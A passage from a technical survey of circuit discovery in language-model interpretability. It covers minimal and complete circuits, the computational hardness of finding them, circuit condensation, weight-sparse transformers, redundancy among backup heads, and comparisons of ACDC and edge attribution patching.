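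The proof also requires that if one ablated part takes some value on one input and another part takes some value on a different input, some input produces both values at once. Trained networks may not satisfy this. For example, if two neurons always take the same value, no input makes one high and the other low.

Monotonicity can also be used to find cardinal-minimal circuits. A blocking set is a set of parts whose removal from the full model breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from every blocking set, since otherwise it would lie within an unfaithful circuit, which is impossible in a monotonic model. A smallest set of parts that includes at least one from every blocking set is therefore a smallest faithful circuit. Without b and c, the five-part model is monotonic, and its blocking sets are {a, d}, {a, e} and {a, d, e}. The smallest set that includes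 a part from each is {a}.

The algorithm lists blocking sets by size, first single parts, then pairs, then triples. After each round, it computes the smallest collection of parts that includes at least one from every blocking set found so far. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this collection, so if the collection passes the faithfulness check, it is cardinal-minimal and the search can stop.

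Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 images of digits, considering only sets of at most three neurons. Even in a network of 34 neurons, that means up to 6,579 sets per image, each needing its own proof. No circuit from the other searches was smaller than the lower bound, and some from the one-at-a-time search matched it. Some of the computed collections passed the check and so, if the assumption holds, were the smallest possible. The binary search finished fastest but produced the largest circuits. These methods are far from working on a language model, and Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the major remaining challenges for verification.

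### Why no fast method always finds the smallest circuit

Better engineering won't entirely remove the computational difficulty. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies circuits made of neurons in multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks like the MLP blocks inside a transformer. One problem it studies is, given a network, one input and a number u, to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on that input.

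They prove that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but a method that quickly found one in every network could also be used to quickly solve a huge family of other problems. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem is even harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), because checking even one candidate requires ruling out a mismatch on every input.

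Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several ways around this, under similar standard assumptions. No fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get as close in percentage terms as the user likes. The problem stays hard even if the network is shallow or the search is limited to tiny circuits. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 8 trillion sets of five, and no method can avoid this kind of growth as the circuit gets larger.

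Quasi-minimal circuits for a single input are an exception, because the binary search finds them quickly. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. The search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* removes one component at a time and runs too fast to be solving the hard problem in general. But it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can behave like good circuits while containing many superfluous components.

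These worst-case results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every network, but a fast method could still succeed on a particular one. Researchers could translate the single-input problem into logical satisfiability, which solvers often handle reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier than the worst case, but they think the evidence so far is against it. They also leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit when its size doesn't matter. Such a circuit may be enough for someone who only wants one without unnecessary components.

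### Retraining a model to shrink its circuits

Some exhaustive tests are feasible if the set of parts under test is small. Adolfi and colleagues show this for checking whether the model's output stays the same no matter which combination of parts is removed from a chosen set. The running time grows exponentially with the size of that set but not with the size of the model. A computer can check all 8,192 subsets of a 13-edge circuit, but a 400-edge circuit has about 10¹²⁰ subsets, which is too many to check.

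*Circuit Condensation* gets circuits down to that size by changing the model. It keeps the original weights fixed, adds an adapter (a small set of trainable weights), and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Cut the weakest 30%, replacing their values with counterfactual ones.
3. Train the adapter until the model, running only through the remaining edges, comes close to the original model's output probabilities.
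4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task is within 0.05 of the full model's and general text prediction has worsened by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo the cut and try one half as large.

The adapter learns from the original model's probabilities, not the correct answers. If it trained on the answers, it could relearn the task through whatever edges remained.

The experiments covered four tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, continuing a repeated sequence, and completing Python documentation. The eight models had up to 4 billion parameters and graphs of 2,041 to 43,993 edges, and the final circuits had between 3 and 1,976 edges. In 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model, these circuits were smaller than those from EAP-IG, the strongest published method tested that doesn't change the weights. The average factor was 8.1, but it varied by task: 18.2 for repeated sequences, 17.7 for IOI, 5.1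 for agreement, and 2.7 for documentation. Without adapter training, the same search gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average. So most of the reduction comes from changing the model rather than from a better search.

The effect was also specific to the behaviour. After a model had gone through the procedure for IOI, an ordinary search found IOI circuits that were a median of 16 times smaller than in the untouched model, while circuits for the other three tasks stayed the same size.

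Of the 19 circuits small enough to test exhaustively, 11 have no smaller faithful subset, so they are subset-minimal. This doesn't prove that they are cardinal-minimal, because a smaller circuit might use edges that the search had discarded. In the worst case, the procedure kept 12 edges when 3 of them were enough.

Many of the larger circuits don't come close to local minimality. In a typical circuit with at most eight edges, removing any one edge lowered accuracy by at least 0.05. But the median share of edges with an effect that large was between 2.5% and 15%, depending on the task, and the largest documentation circuit had none. Removing a whole circuit still lowered accuracy sharply. On IOI, it fell from 0.99 to 0.52, about chance, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.98.

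*Circuit Condensation* also removed pairs of edges from 48 circuits. In every circuit, at least one pair had a joint effect that differed from the sum of the two edges' separate effects. A test that removes single edges from the intact circuit can't detect these interactions, which are why a locally minimal circuit may not be subset-minimal.

These findings are all about the adapted model, but people usually want a circuit to explain the original. The small circuit's outputs agree fairly well with the original model's. It chose the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test examples, with a median KL divergence of 0.215. In 10 of the 11 cases where a comparison was possible, it predicted the original model's mistakes better than an equally large circuit found without retraining. A circuit selected from the original model in the usual way also typically contained all of the small circuit's edges.

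None of that proves that the computation is unchanged, and one result suggests that it changed. In GPT-2 small, *Circuit Condensation* altered the information that Wang and colleagues attribute to the S-Inhibition Heads, which should reverse the answer. The answer flipped in 93% of sentence pairs in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% when the same edges were changed in the unmodified model. The original model probably sends some of this information along other routes, which the condensed circuit wouldn't reveal. The edge count also leaves out any computation that the adapter does inside the remaining components, so a three-edge circuit may be less simple than it sounds.

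### Training a model with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by researchers at OpenAI, describes transformers trained from scratch with nearly all their weights at zero. After every training step, the procedure keeps only the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

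Nodes and edges here are much smaller units than in the head-level graphs of the previous sections. A node is a single neuron or a single channel (one number in the residual stream or in an attention head), and an edge is one nonzero weight, so a nine-edge circuit in such a model is not comparable with a nine-edge circuit between heads.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they trained a set of on–off switches, one per node, to jointly minimise the task loss and the number of active nodes. They set switched-off nodes to their mean values. The target loss was 0.15, equivalent to about 86% probability on the right token. At any given loss, circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

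One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 edges to select the single or double quotation mark that should close a string. At the opening mark, an early MLP block produces one signal that is positive for either kind of mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head near the output uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges in the whole model, so the circuit uses about a fifth of them.

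Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The researchers predicted that a longer list should dilute the average and cause errors. The complete model did fail this way on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a low loss on the original task, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a failure that they had not used to find it.

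The automatic search, which used trained switches, left some nodes in these circuits that had almost no effect. The researchers removed these nodes by hand, spending about a day on each circuit they interpreted. For the bracket circuit, they also removed redundant nodes and scaled up others to compensate. The 7-node version is therefore not strictly a subset of the model, and none of the four definitions applies to it without adjustment. The researchers think the redundancy was probably harmless but warn that merging nodes like this can hide real complexity.

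A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studied single weights instead of circuits and found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be interpreted individually, which wasn't true of dense models. This supports the hope that people can read a sparse model's connections directly, without first choosing a task and pruning for it.

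Unlike a condensed circuit, a circuit in a weight-sparse model describes the model exactly as it came out of training, but that model is different from the ones people use. Weight-sparse transformers are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the OpenAI researchers doubt that they will ever match frontier systems. The researchers also had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

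As a remedy, they propose training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between the two models' activations before every attention layer and MLP block. Training penalises the pair if switching from one model to the other partway through changes the dense model's output. A circuit in the sparse model would then be a candidate explanation of the dense one. The results are preliminary. Matching the models at every layer constrains them more tightly than matching only their final outputs, which is what *Circuit Condensation* does. However, the two models can still compute the same result in different ways within a layer.

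## Why smaller circuits leave out redundant parts

The searches described so far look for the smallest circuit that stays faithful. Wang and colleagues had already given a reason to distrust that goal. Their 13-head version of the IOI circuit, which they call naive, leaves out the backup and negative heads, two Induction Heads and one Duplicate Token Head. Its average score is within 0.1 of the model's, while the 26-head circuit misses by 0.46. (These figures come from the preprint. The conference abstract by Wang and colleagues counts 28 heads instead of 26.)

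The naive circuit is both smaller and more faithful than the full 26-head circuit, so the full circuit would look like a mistake on a plot of size against faithfulness.

The naive circuit's good score is probably partly luck, because it leaves out both the negative heads and the backup heads, and these omissions change the score in opposite directions. In the minimality results, the 26-head circuit without its two negative heads scores 4.07, well above the model's score. Leaving out the backup heads tends to lower the score.

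*Have Faith in Faithfulness* raises a similar suspicion about another task, in which GPT-2 small names an object's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. With a budget of 2,000 edges, one fast search method found a fully faithful circuit. Circuits built from direct measurements of each edge's effect never reached full faithfulness. The paper warns that the fast method may have done so by missing important heads that make the right answer less likely.

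### Removing the same heads from the circuit and the model

The completeness test of Wang and colleagues can expose such omissions. For a set K of heads inside the circuit C, the incompleteness score is

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

where F(M \ K) is the average logit difference of the full model with only the heads in K ablated. A circuit is complete if this score is small for every possible K.

Let K be the three Name Movers. Without them the model still scores about 3.4, because the backup heads take over. The naive circuit has no backup heads to take over the copying. If its score falls to around zero, the incompleteness score is about 3.4, nearly all of the model's performance.

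The 26-head circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled K in three ways:

| Choice of K | 26-head circuit | Naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of heads | small scores | model scores much higher than the circuit |
| Whole classes of heads | small scores | model scores much higher than the circuit |
| Greedy search for a bad case | scores up to 3.09 | similarly large scores |

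The larger circuit looks better in the first two rows, though its advantage may be smaller than the table suggests. In the minimality results, the 26-head circuit scores 2.11 without its Name Movers, about 1.3 lower than the model scores without them. That gap isn't obviously small, although part of it may come from the 0.48 discrepancy between the minimality and faithfulness results.

The greedy search builds K one head at a time. At each step it samples a few of the circuit's remaining heads at random and adds the one with the largest effect. The worst set it found produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's score. By this test, neither circuit is complete, and the thirteen extra heads make little difference.

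Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the larger circuit is missing, because the sets of heads that broke it mix heads with different functions. One set consists of a negative head, an Induction Head and both Previous Token Heads. They also describe the search inconsistently. In the text, it maximises the incompleteness score, but in the printed algorithm it maximises the change in the circuit's own score. The result of 3.09 counts against the circuit either way, since a single bad K is enough to show that it is incomplete. But a search that did maximise the incompleteness score might find a worse K.

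### What a size penalty does to duplicate paths

Suppose that a model has two paths for a task and either is enough by itself. A search that looks for small, faithful circuits in effect minimises

error + λ × number of edges

where λ is the penalty per edge. If the paths have p and q edges, keeping both costs λ(p + q), while keeping only the first costs λp. The error is zero in both cases. For any positive λ, however tiny, the search does better by deleting one path. Raising the limit on size doesn't bring the path back either, as long as the search can spend the extra edges on something that reduces the error.

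Real duplicates are rarely perfect. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce two modules that do exactly the same thing, but more likely to produce two that coincide on one narrow task. The second path then improves faithfulness a little. If it has 10 edges and reduces the error by 0.05, the search keeps it when the per-edge penalty λ is below 0.005 and deletes it when λ is higher. As λ rises, the search deletes more of these partial duplicates, and each deletion lowers faithfulness slightly. Smaller circuits therefore tend to be less complete, and the faithfulness curve can stay nearly flat as completeness falls.

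In the five-part model from the previous section, d and e together exactly duplicate a (a alone, or d and e together, give a score of 3, while b adds 2 and c subtracts 2). The smallest faithful circuit, {a}, therefore fails the completeness test. Removing K = {a} drops the circuit to 0, while the model still gets its full score of 3 through d and e, so the incompleteness score is 3.

The circuit {a, d, e} passes all three of Wang and colleagues' tests. It scores 3, it matches the model whichever of its parts are missing, and each part matters once a suitable other part is gone. The full set of five parts also passes all three. The tests don't distinguish the two because K contains only parts of the circuit. When the circuit is {a, d, e}, b and c always stay in the model, where they cancel each other. If b alone failed, the model's score would fall to 1, which could not have been predicted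 from the supposedly complete circuit.

Completeness still narrows the choice. Ten of the 32 possible circuits in this model are faithful, and only two of those are complete. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* similarly notes that many circuits can reach a given level of faithfulness, but one that is both faithful and complete should be close to unique.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses redundancy by sorting a circuit's edges into three kinds of gate. Each gate has a receiving component and one or more senders. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all its senders are working. In an OR gate, any one sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender makes a separate contribution.

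There are two ways to test a sender. Noising starts from a normal run and corrupts one sender's value, as the ablation experiments so far have done. Denoising starts from a run on the altered input and restores one sender's normal value. Chen and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two attention heads as senders, using a different activation function for each gate. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER version, where one head outputs 1.5.

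| Gate | Noising: corrupt one sender | Denoising: restore one sender |
|---|---|---|
| AND | output falls from 1 to 0 | output stays at 0 |
| OR | output stays at 1 | output rises from 0 to 1 |
| ADDER | output falls from 2.5 to 1.5 or 1 | output rises from 0 to 1 or 1.5 |

Noising therefore finds every edge of the AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds every edge of the OR and ADDER gates. Most discovery methods use noising, so they can miss edges of OR gates.

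Circuit discovery methods differ in how much of an OR gate they miss. ACDC tests edges one at a time. Removing the first sender's edge doesn't change the output, so ACDC deletes it. With the first gone, removing the second makes the output collapse, so that edge stays. Which sender survives depends on the order of the search. Edge Pruning, which trains a switch for every edge, also keeps one sender, and which one depends on the switches' starting values. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each edge's effect while all the others are intact, so both senders look useless and EAP can miss the whole gate.

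Chen and colleagues conclude that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all AND edges, all ADDER edges and one edge from each OR gate. They define completeness by how badly the model does the task once the whole circuit is removed, rather than by sampling sets K, which they consider unreliable. By this definition, the smallest complete circuit contains all OR edges, all ADDER edges and one edge from each AND gate, because breaking one edge of an AND gate disables the gate.

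This removal test corresponds to the incompleteness score when K is the whole circuit. It takes much less compute, but a faithful circuit can pass it while missing part of a backup path. For example, the circuit {a, d} in the five-part model scores 3 by itself, and the model scores 0 without it, so the circuit is faithful and passes the removal test. But it lacks e, so removing a alone leaves the circuit at 0 and the model at 3. The rules about AND and OR edges don't cover this case because Chen and colleagues assume that every gate feeds the output directly, while here d and e form an AND gate that feeds an OR gate.

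#### Combining the two tests

To recover all three gates, Chen and colleagues measure each edge with both noising and denoising. In ACDC and EAP, they add the two effects. In Edge Pruning, they train the two sets of switches separately and average them, because training on both goals at once can make the gradients interfere. The combined method takes more computation than noising alone, but only by a constant factor, and it doesn't require testing combinations of edges.

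Comparing the two circuits also labels each edge with a gate type. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. These labels are reliable only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and these are mislabelled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges. They tested this choice on IOI by keeping the noising circuit at 100 edges and varying the denoising circuit from 60 to 140, and found that mislabelling was acceptable when the sizes were close.

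They then removed one or two edges leading into the same receiver. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one. This is a fair check of the gate labels, since the procedure that assigned them never tested edges in pairs.

#### What happens at a fixed size

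The main experiments used GPT-2 small on IOI, the Greater-Than task and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 edges. Chen and colleagues found that removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for EAP, as the analysis predicts.

The combined method hardly reduced faithfulness. For ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and circuits from denoising alone were less faithful. For EAP, the combined circuits were clearly more faithful, presumably because noising had missed OR gates entirely. These results are somewhat surprising, since redundant edges take up places that other edges could fill. The explanation may be that ADDER gates contribute the most to the output, and that EAP and Edge Pruning find relatively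 few OR edges even with the combined method, so including them displaces few other edges.

Smaller circuits don't have to be as incomplete as existing methods make them. Some of the loss comes from testing edges only by noising, and researchers can reduce it without making the circuit larger. Chen and colleagues say their contribution is mostly theoretical, because the circuits being compared are equally faithful, which makes it hard to show that theirs are better.

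Redundancy also makes circuits less reproducible. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For IOI with Edge Pruning, pairs of noising circuits differed by 8.4 more edges than pairs of combined circuits at a size of 100 edges, and by 509.5 more at a size of 5,000. They attribute the increase to the larger number of OR gates in larger circuits. But the two differences are 8% and 10% of the circuit's size, so most of the increase follows from size. For ACDC the differences are 3.4 and 127 edges, or about 3% at both sizes. The results do support the narrower claim that noising chooses arbitrarily among duplicates and that adding denoising reduces this arbitrariness.

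In the IOI circuit that ACDC found, the AND and OR labels mostly make sense. OR gates tend to join senders with the same job, such as several Induction Heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head. AND gates tend to join senders with different jobs, such as the Duplicate Token Head and Previous Token Head that an Induction Head needs input from.

The backup heads fit this scheme less well. Both senders in an OR gate are active in the normal run, whereas most of a backup head's contribution appears only after the Name Movers are removed. In a denoising test the Name Movers still run, but on altered input, so restoring a backup head may not trigger its backup role. Wang and colleagues didn't establish what triggers that role, so it's hard to predict whether the combined method would find all eight backup heads.

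### Completeness at every circuit size

Measuring how completeness changes with size requires circuits of different sizes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) plot both completeness and faithfulness against circuit size. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the model's units on 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types, took the top k units as the circuit, and evaluated it on 40 other pairs while varying k.

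Faithfulness here is the normalised score f, with mean ablation of everything outside the circuit. For completeness they do the reverse, ablating the circuit and normalising the score that remains:

completeness = (m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The name "completeness" is confusing because a low value is good. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the five-part model, {a} has a faithfulness of 1 but also a completeness of 1, because removing it changes nothing.

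Circuits made of individual MLP neurons, measured just before the MLP's last projection, were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP's output. With RelP, a ranking method that estimates every neuron's effect in one backward pass through a linearised version of the model, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

Edge circuits were less compact. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness, with good completeness. They describe this as 10% of the candidate edges, but they also say there are at most 500,000 candidates per example, which would make it at least 20%.

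The neuron result shows that small, faithful circuits don't always leave a working duplicate behind. Removing these 200 neurons eliminates almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. This is probably because the neurons' effects mostly add up, like those of the senders in an ADDER gate. A ranking then gives credit to all of them, so the top 200 include both the circuit's main contributors and any neurons that could have replaced them. Another likely reason is that the method ranks neurons instead of searching for the smallest sufficient set, so it doesn't drop a neuron merely because another does similar work.

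This result has limits. The completeness score removes the whole circuit at once, so a circuit such as {a, d} can pass this test and still lack part of a backup path. The circuits also consist only of MLP neurons, so the curves provide little evidence about redundancy among attention heads, where Wang and colleagues found the IOI backups. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task. Still, plotting both measures is better than plotting faithfulness alone, because {a} and {a, d, e} would have the same faithfulness but very different completeness.

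### Whether a circuit should include its backups

Leaving out the backup heads is defensible because GPT-2 small never loses its Name Movers in ordinary use, and the backups don't normally move the name to the output. Wang and colleagues guess that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. If so, they are a side effect of training, and an explanation of how the model completes a sentence is clearer without them.

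Knowing just the core mechanism can also be useful. Since the circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating the other name would confuse the model. They tested passages that start with "John and Mary went to the store", mention Mary again in a separate sentence, and stop just before naming the person John gives milk to. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. They didn't need to know about backup heads to make this prediction, although they concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

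Full completeness also requires a circuit to match the model no matter which of the circuit's heads are removed, including odd combinations that no one would have a reason to remove. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* objects that such testing takes a lot of compute and that it's unclear which ablations are sensible.

The case for including backups is strongest when someone plans to intervene on the model. If they removed the three Name Movers to stop the model from completing these sentences, it would still complete them almost as well. Nothing in the naive circuit indicates this, so someone who inspects those three heads could also wrongly assume that nothing else can do their job.

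Completeness matters even if you only want to explain how the model normally works. A faithfulness test ablates most of the model, which can activate parts that normally do little. A search could therefore return a circuit that contains backups but no Name Movers, and that circuit could look faithful even though the model doesn't normally use that route.

Leaving out backups is different from leaving out parts that are active in the normal run, though a size penalty can remove both. If both senders of an OR gate are active on every input, a circuit with only one of them misdescribes the normal run. Even if one excuses its missing backups, the naive IOI circuit describes normal behaviour incompletely, because it omits the negative heads, which are active on ordinary IOI sentences. Faithfulness and size don't distinguish these omissions from missing backups, so researchers have to check what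 an omitted part does in the intact model to decide whether leaving it out is acceptable.

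## Removing edges by threshold and by ranking: ACDC and edge attribution patching

A faithfulness curve needs circuits of many sizes, more than anyone would build by hand. Two methods from 2023 produce them automatically. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) removes edges one at a time, and a threshold determines how many remain. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge once, then forms a circuit of any size from the highest-scoring edges. The two methods' curves look alike on a plot, but they differ in how the circuits along each curve are related to one another.

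### How ACDC deletes edges

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC to automate a routine that researchers were already carrying out by hand. The search begins with every edge of the model in the circuit. It visits the components from the output back to the input, and at each one it tries every incoming edge in turn:

1. Ablate the edge, along with all the edges deleted so far, using values from an altered prompt.
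2. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, averaged over the prompts.
3. Delete the edge permanently if ablating it raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ. Otherwise restore it.

The one-at-a-time search that Hadad and colleagues analyse checks whether the remaining circuit is still faithful, whereas ACDC checks only how much the latest deletion increased the divergence. Thousands of small increases can add up, so the threshold τ doesn't limit the final divergence.

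In a small invented graph, heads A and B each read the input and write to the output, and a direct edge runs from the input to the output. A and B do nearly the same job, so the KL divergence is 0.02 without B and 0.04 without A, but 1.00 without either. Ablating the direct edge always adds 0.05. The table shows how ACDC processes the five edges at two thresholds, testing B before A.

| Edge tested | Rise in KL divergence | τ = 0.03 | τ = 0.10 |
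|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0.02 | delete | delete |
| A → output | 0.98 | keep | keep |
| input → output | 0.05 | keep | delete |
| input → B | 0 | delete | delete |
| input → A | 0.98 | keep | keep |

The lower threshold leaves three edges and a divergence of 0.02, while the higher one leaves two edges and a divergence of 0.07. In both runs, deleting the edge from the input to B does not change the divergence, because B has no outgoing edges left.

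A and B form something close to an OR gate, so the one that ACDC keeps can depend on the order of testing. If ACDC tests A first at τ = 0.10, it deletes A's path and keeps B's, which gives another two-edge circuit, with a divergence of 0.09. This circuit shares no edges with the first and is less faithful at the same size. At τ = 0.03 the order makes no difference, because removing A raises the divergence by 0.04, which is enough for ACDC to keep it.

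No one order of visiting a model's components is inherently correct. ACDC normally goes from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. But on one task, continuing repeated sequences, the paper reports better results from visiting the heads in increasing order.

The threshold also affects which kinds of component ACDC finds. On IOI, a run with τ = 0.0575 found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified, but missed the negative heads, which lower the logit of the right answer. A run with τ = 0.00398 recovered 443 edges, including some between the two negative heads, but also included heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't documented, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The ACDC paper calls many of the additions extraneous. Some may be real parts of the mechanism that the manual analysis missed, and a sweep over τ can't distinguish these from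 the extraneous ones.

### Sweeping the threshold against hand-found circuits

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* evaluated ACDC against two older pruning methods, both adapted for the comparison. Subnetwork Probing trains a mask over the model's components by gradient descent, with a penalty λ on the number it keeps. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then keeps the top k. The paper ran all three methods at many settings of τ, λ or k and compared each resulting circuit with one found by hand.

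Each setting gives two rates: the share of the hand-found circuit's edges that the method recovered, and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting one rate against the other over all settings gives a curve, and the area under it summarises how well the method performs. An area of 1 means the method separates the two groups of edges perfectly, and random guessing would give 0.5. The docstring task is to pick the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

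| Task | What the search minimised | ACDC | Head importance | Subnetwork Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| Docstring | task score (negated) | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 |
| Greater-Than | task score (negated) | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 |
| IOI | task score (negated) | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |

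ACDC comes first on all three tasks when it minimises KL divergence. The same holds when the comparison counts components instead of edges, which is fairer to the other two methods because they select components. When ACDC maximises the task score instead, it drops below chance on Greater-Than. (The paper's main text also credits ACDC with the best result on a small compiled program that reverses lists, but its own table gives 0.200 for ACDC and 0.577 for head importance.)

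ACDC does badly with the task score because the rule deletes any edge whose removal improves the score, including every edge that pushes against the right answer. Some IOI circuits in the paper reached logit differences above 15, when the model's own is about 4. KL divergence penalises a mismatch in either direction. The paper also reports unstable results from making ACDC match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it. In one early run, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as ACDC removed edges.

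How much a high area means depends on the quality of the hand-found circuit it is measured against, as the docstring circuits show most clearly. Every circuit in this table comes from the same four-layer model.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
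| Hand-found reference circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

With everything else ablated, the reference circuit ranks a wrong variable name above the right one. A method that recovered this circuit perfectly would score 1, even though the circuit fails the task. The 34-edge ACDC circuit closely resembles the reference and fails in the same way. The paper's researchers reconstructed the reference circuit's 37 edges from a written description whose authors had no software to test them, which may explain the failure. Because the reference circuit fails, ACDC's area of 0.982 is evidence that ACDC agrees with people, but not that either has found a working circuit.

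Plotting KL divergence directly against the number of edges avoids the problem. The paper includes such a plot for repeated sequences in a two-layer model with 305 edges. Above about 20 edges, ACDC produced every circuit on the frontier. The paper also reports a test on the same model with its weights shuffled, so that no mechanism for the task remained. Head importance and Subnetwork Probing could still partly reproduce the original behaviour when they used zero ablation, which suggests that they can find circuits that aren't there.

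### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC runs the model over the prompts once for every edge it tests. For GPT-2 small, that means more than 32,000 runs if it treats each head's inputs separately. A coarser IOI search, which merged those inputs and used only 50 prompts, took eight minutes on one GPU. Some searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges took hours.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those runs with an estimate. The score of the edge from component u to component v is

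(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂m/∂xᵥ

Here zᵤ is u's output on the original prompt, and z′ᵤ is its output on the altered one. The second factor is the gradient of the task score m with respect to v's input, which measures how fast m changes with that input. The product of the two factors estimates how much m would change if the edge carried the altered value. This estimate is first-order because it assumes m keeps changing at its initial rate throughout the change in input.

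Scoring all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. The forward passes supply the two sets of outputs, and the backward pass supplies the gradients. Edges into the same input share a gradient, because that input is a sum and the same change in any term has the same effect. Scoring another edge takes only one more multiplication.

EAP ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k, so it can include edges that work against the right answer. In IOI, edges from the negative heads tended to have large positive scores, because ablating them raises the logit difference, while edges from the Name Movers had large negative scores. Edges from the earlier classes of heads had scores centred on zero, so a small k may capture the later parts of the mechanism but miss the earlier ones.

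EAP can't use KL divergence as its metric. On the original prompt with nothing ablated, the circuit and the model are identical and the divergence is 0. Because 0 is the minimum, the gradient is also 0, and every edge would get a score of 0.

In the same kind of test against hand-found circuits, EAP had the largest area under the curve on two of three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. Syed and colleagues conclude that EAP outperforms all the earlier methods, partly because it takes less compute. But they overstate ACDC's compute when they write that its number of passes grows exponentially with the number of components. ACDC tests each edge once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

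The success is a little surprising, because the estimates are poor. In the docstring model, Syed and colleagues compared each edge's EAP score with the measured effect of ablating that edge. The scores explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects. They also took the fitted line's slope of 0.53 to mean that EAP makes effects look twice as large as they are. If they used an ordinary least-squares fit, that doesn't follow. A weak correlation flattens the line by itself, and at this correlation (0.52), two sets of numbers with about the same spread would give a slope of 0.53.

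Edge attribution patching clearly overestimated the effect of some edges, all of them from the model's initial encoding of the text. Syed and colleagues gradually changed each of these edges from its original value to its altered one. The task score changed quickly at first and then levelled off or reversed, so the initial slope predicted too large a change.

### When the slope is zero

The opposite error is worse for circuit discovery, because it can hide an important edge completely. Suppose an edge carries one number e, which is 5 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. The logit difference m equals e up to 2.5 and stays at 2.5 beyond that, so m = min(e, 2.5). Ablating the edge lowers m from 2.5 to 0, a change of −2.5. But the slope at e = 5 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of (0 − 5) × 0 = 0.

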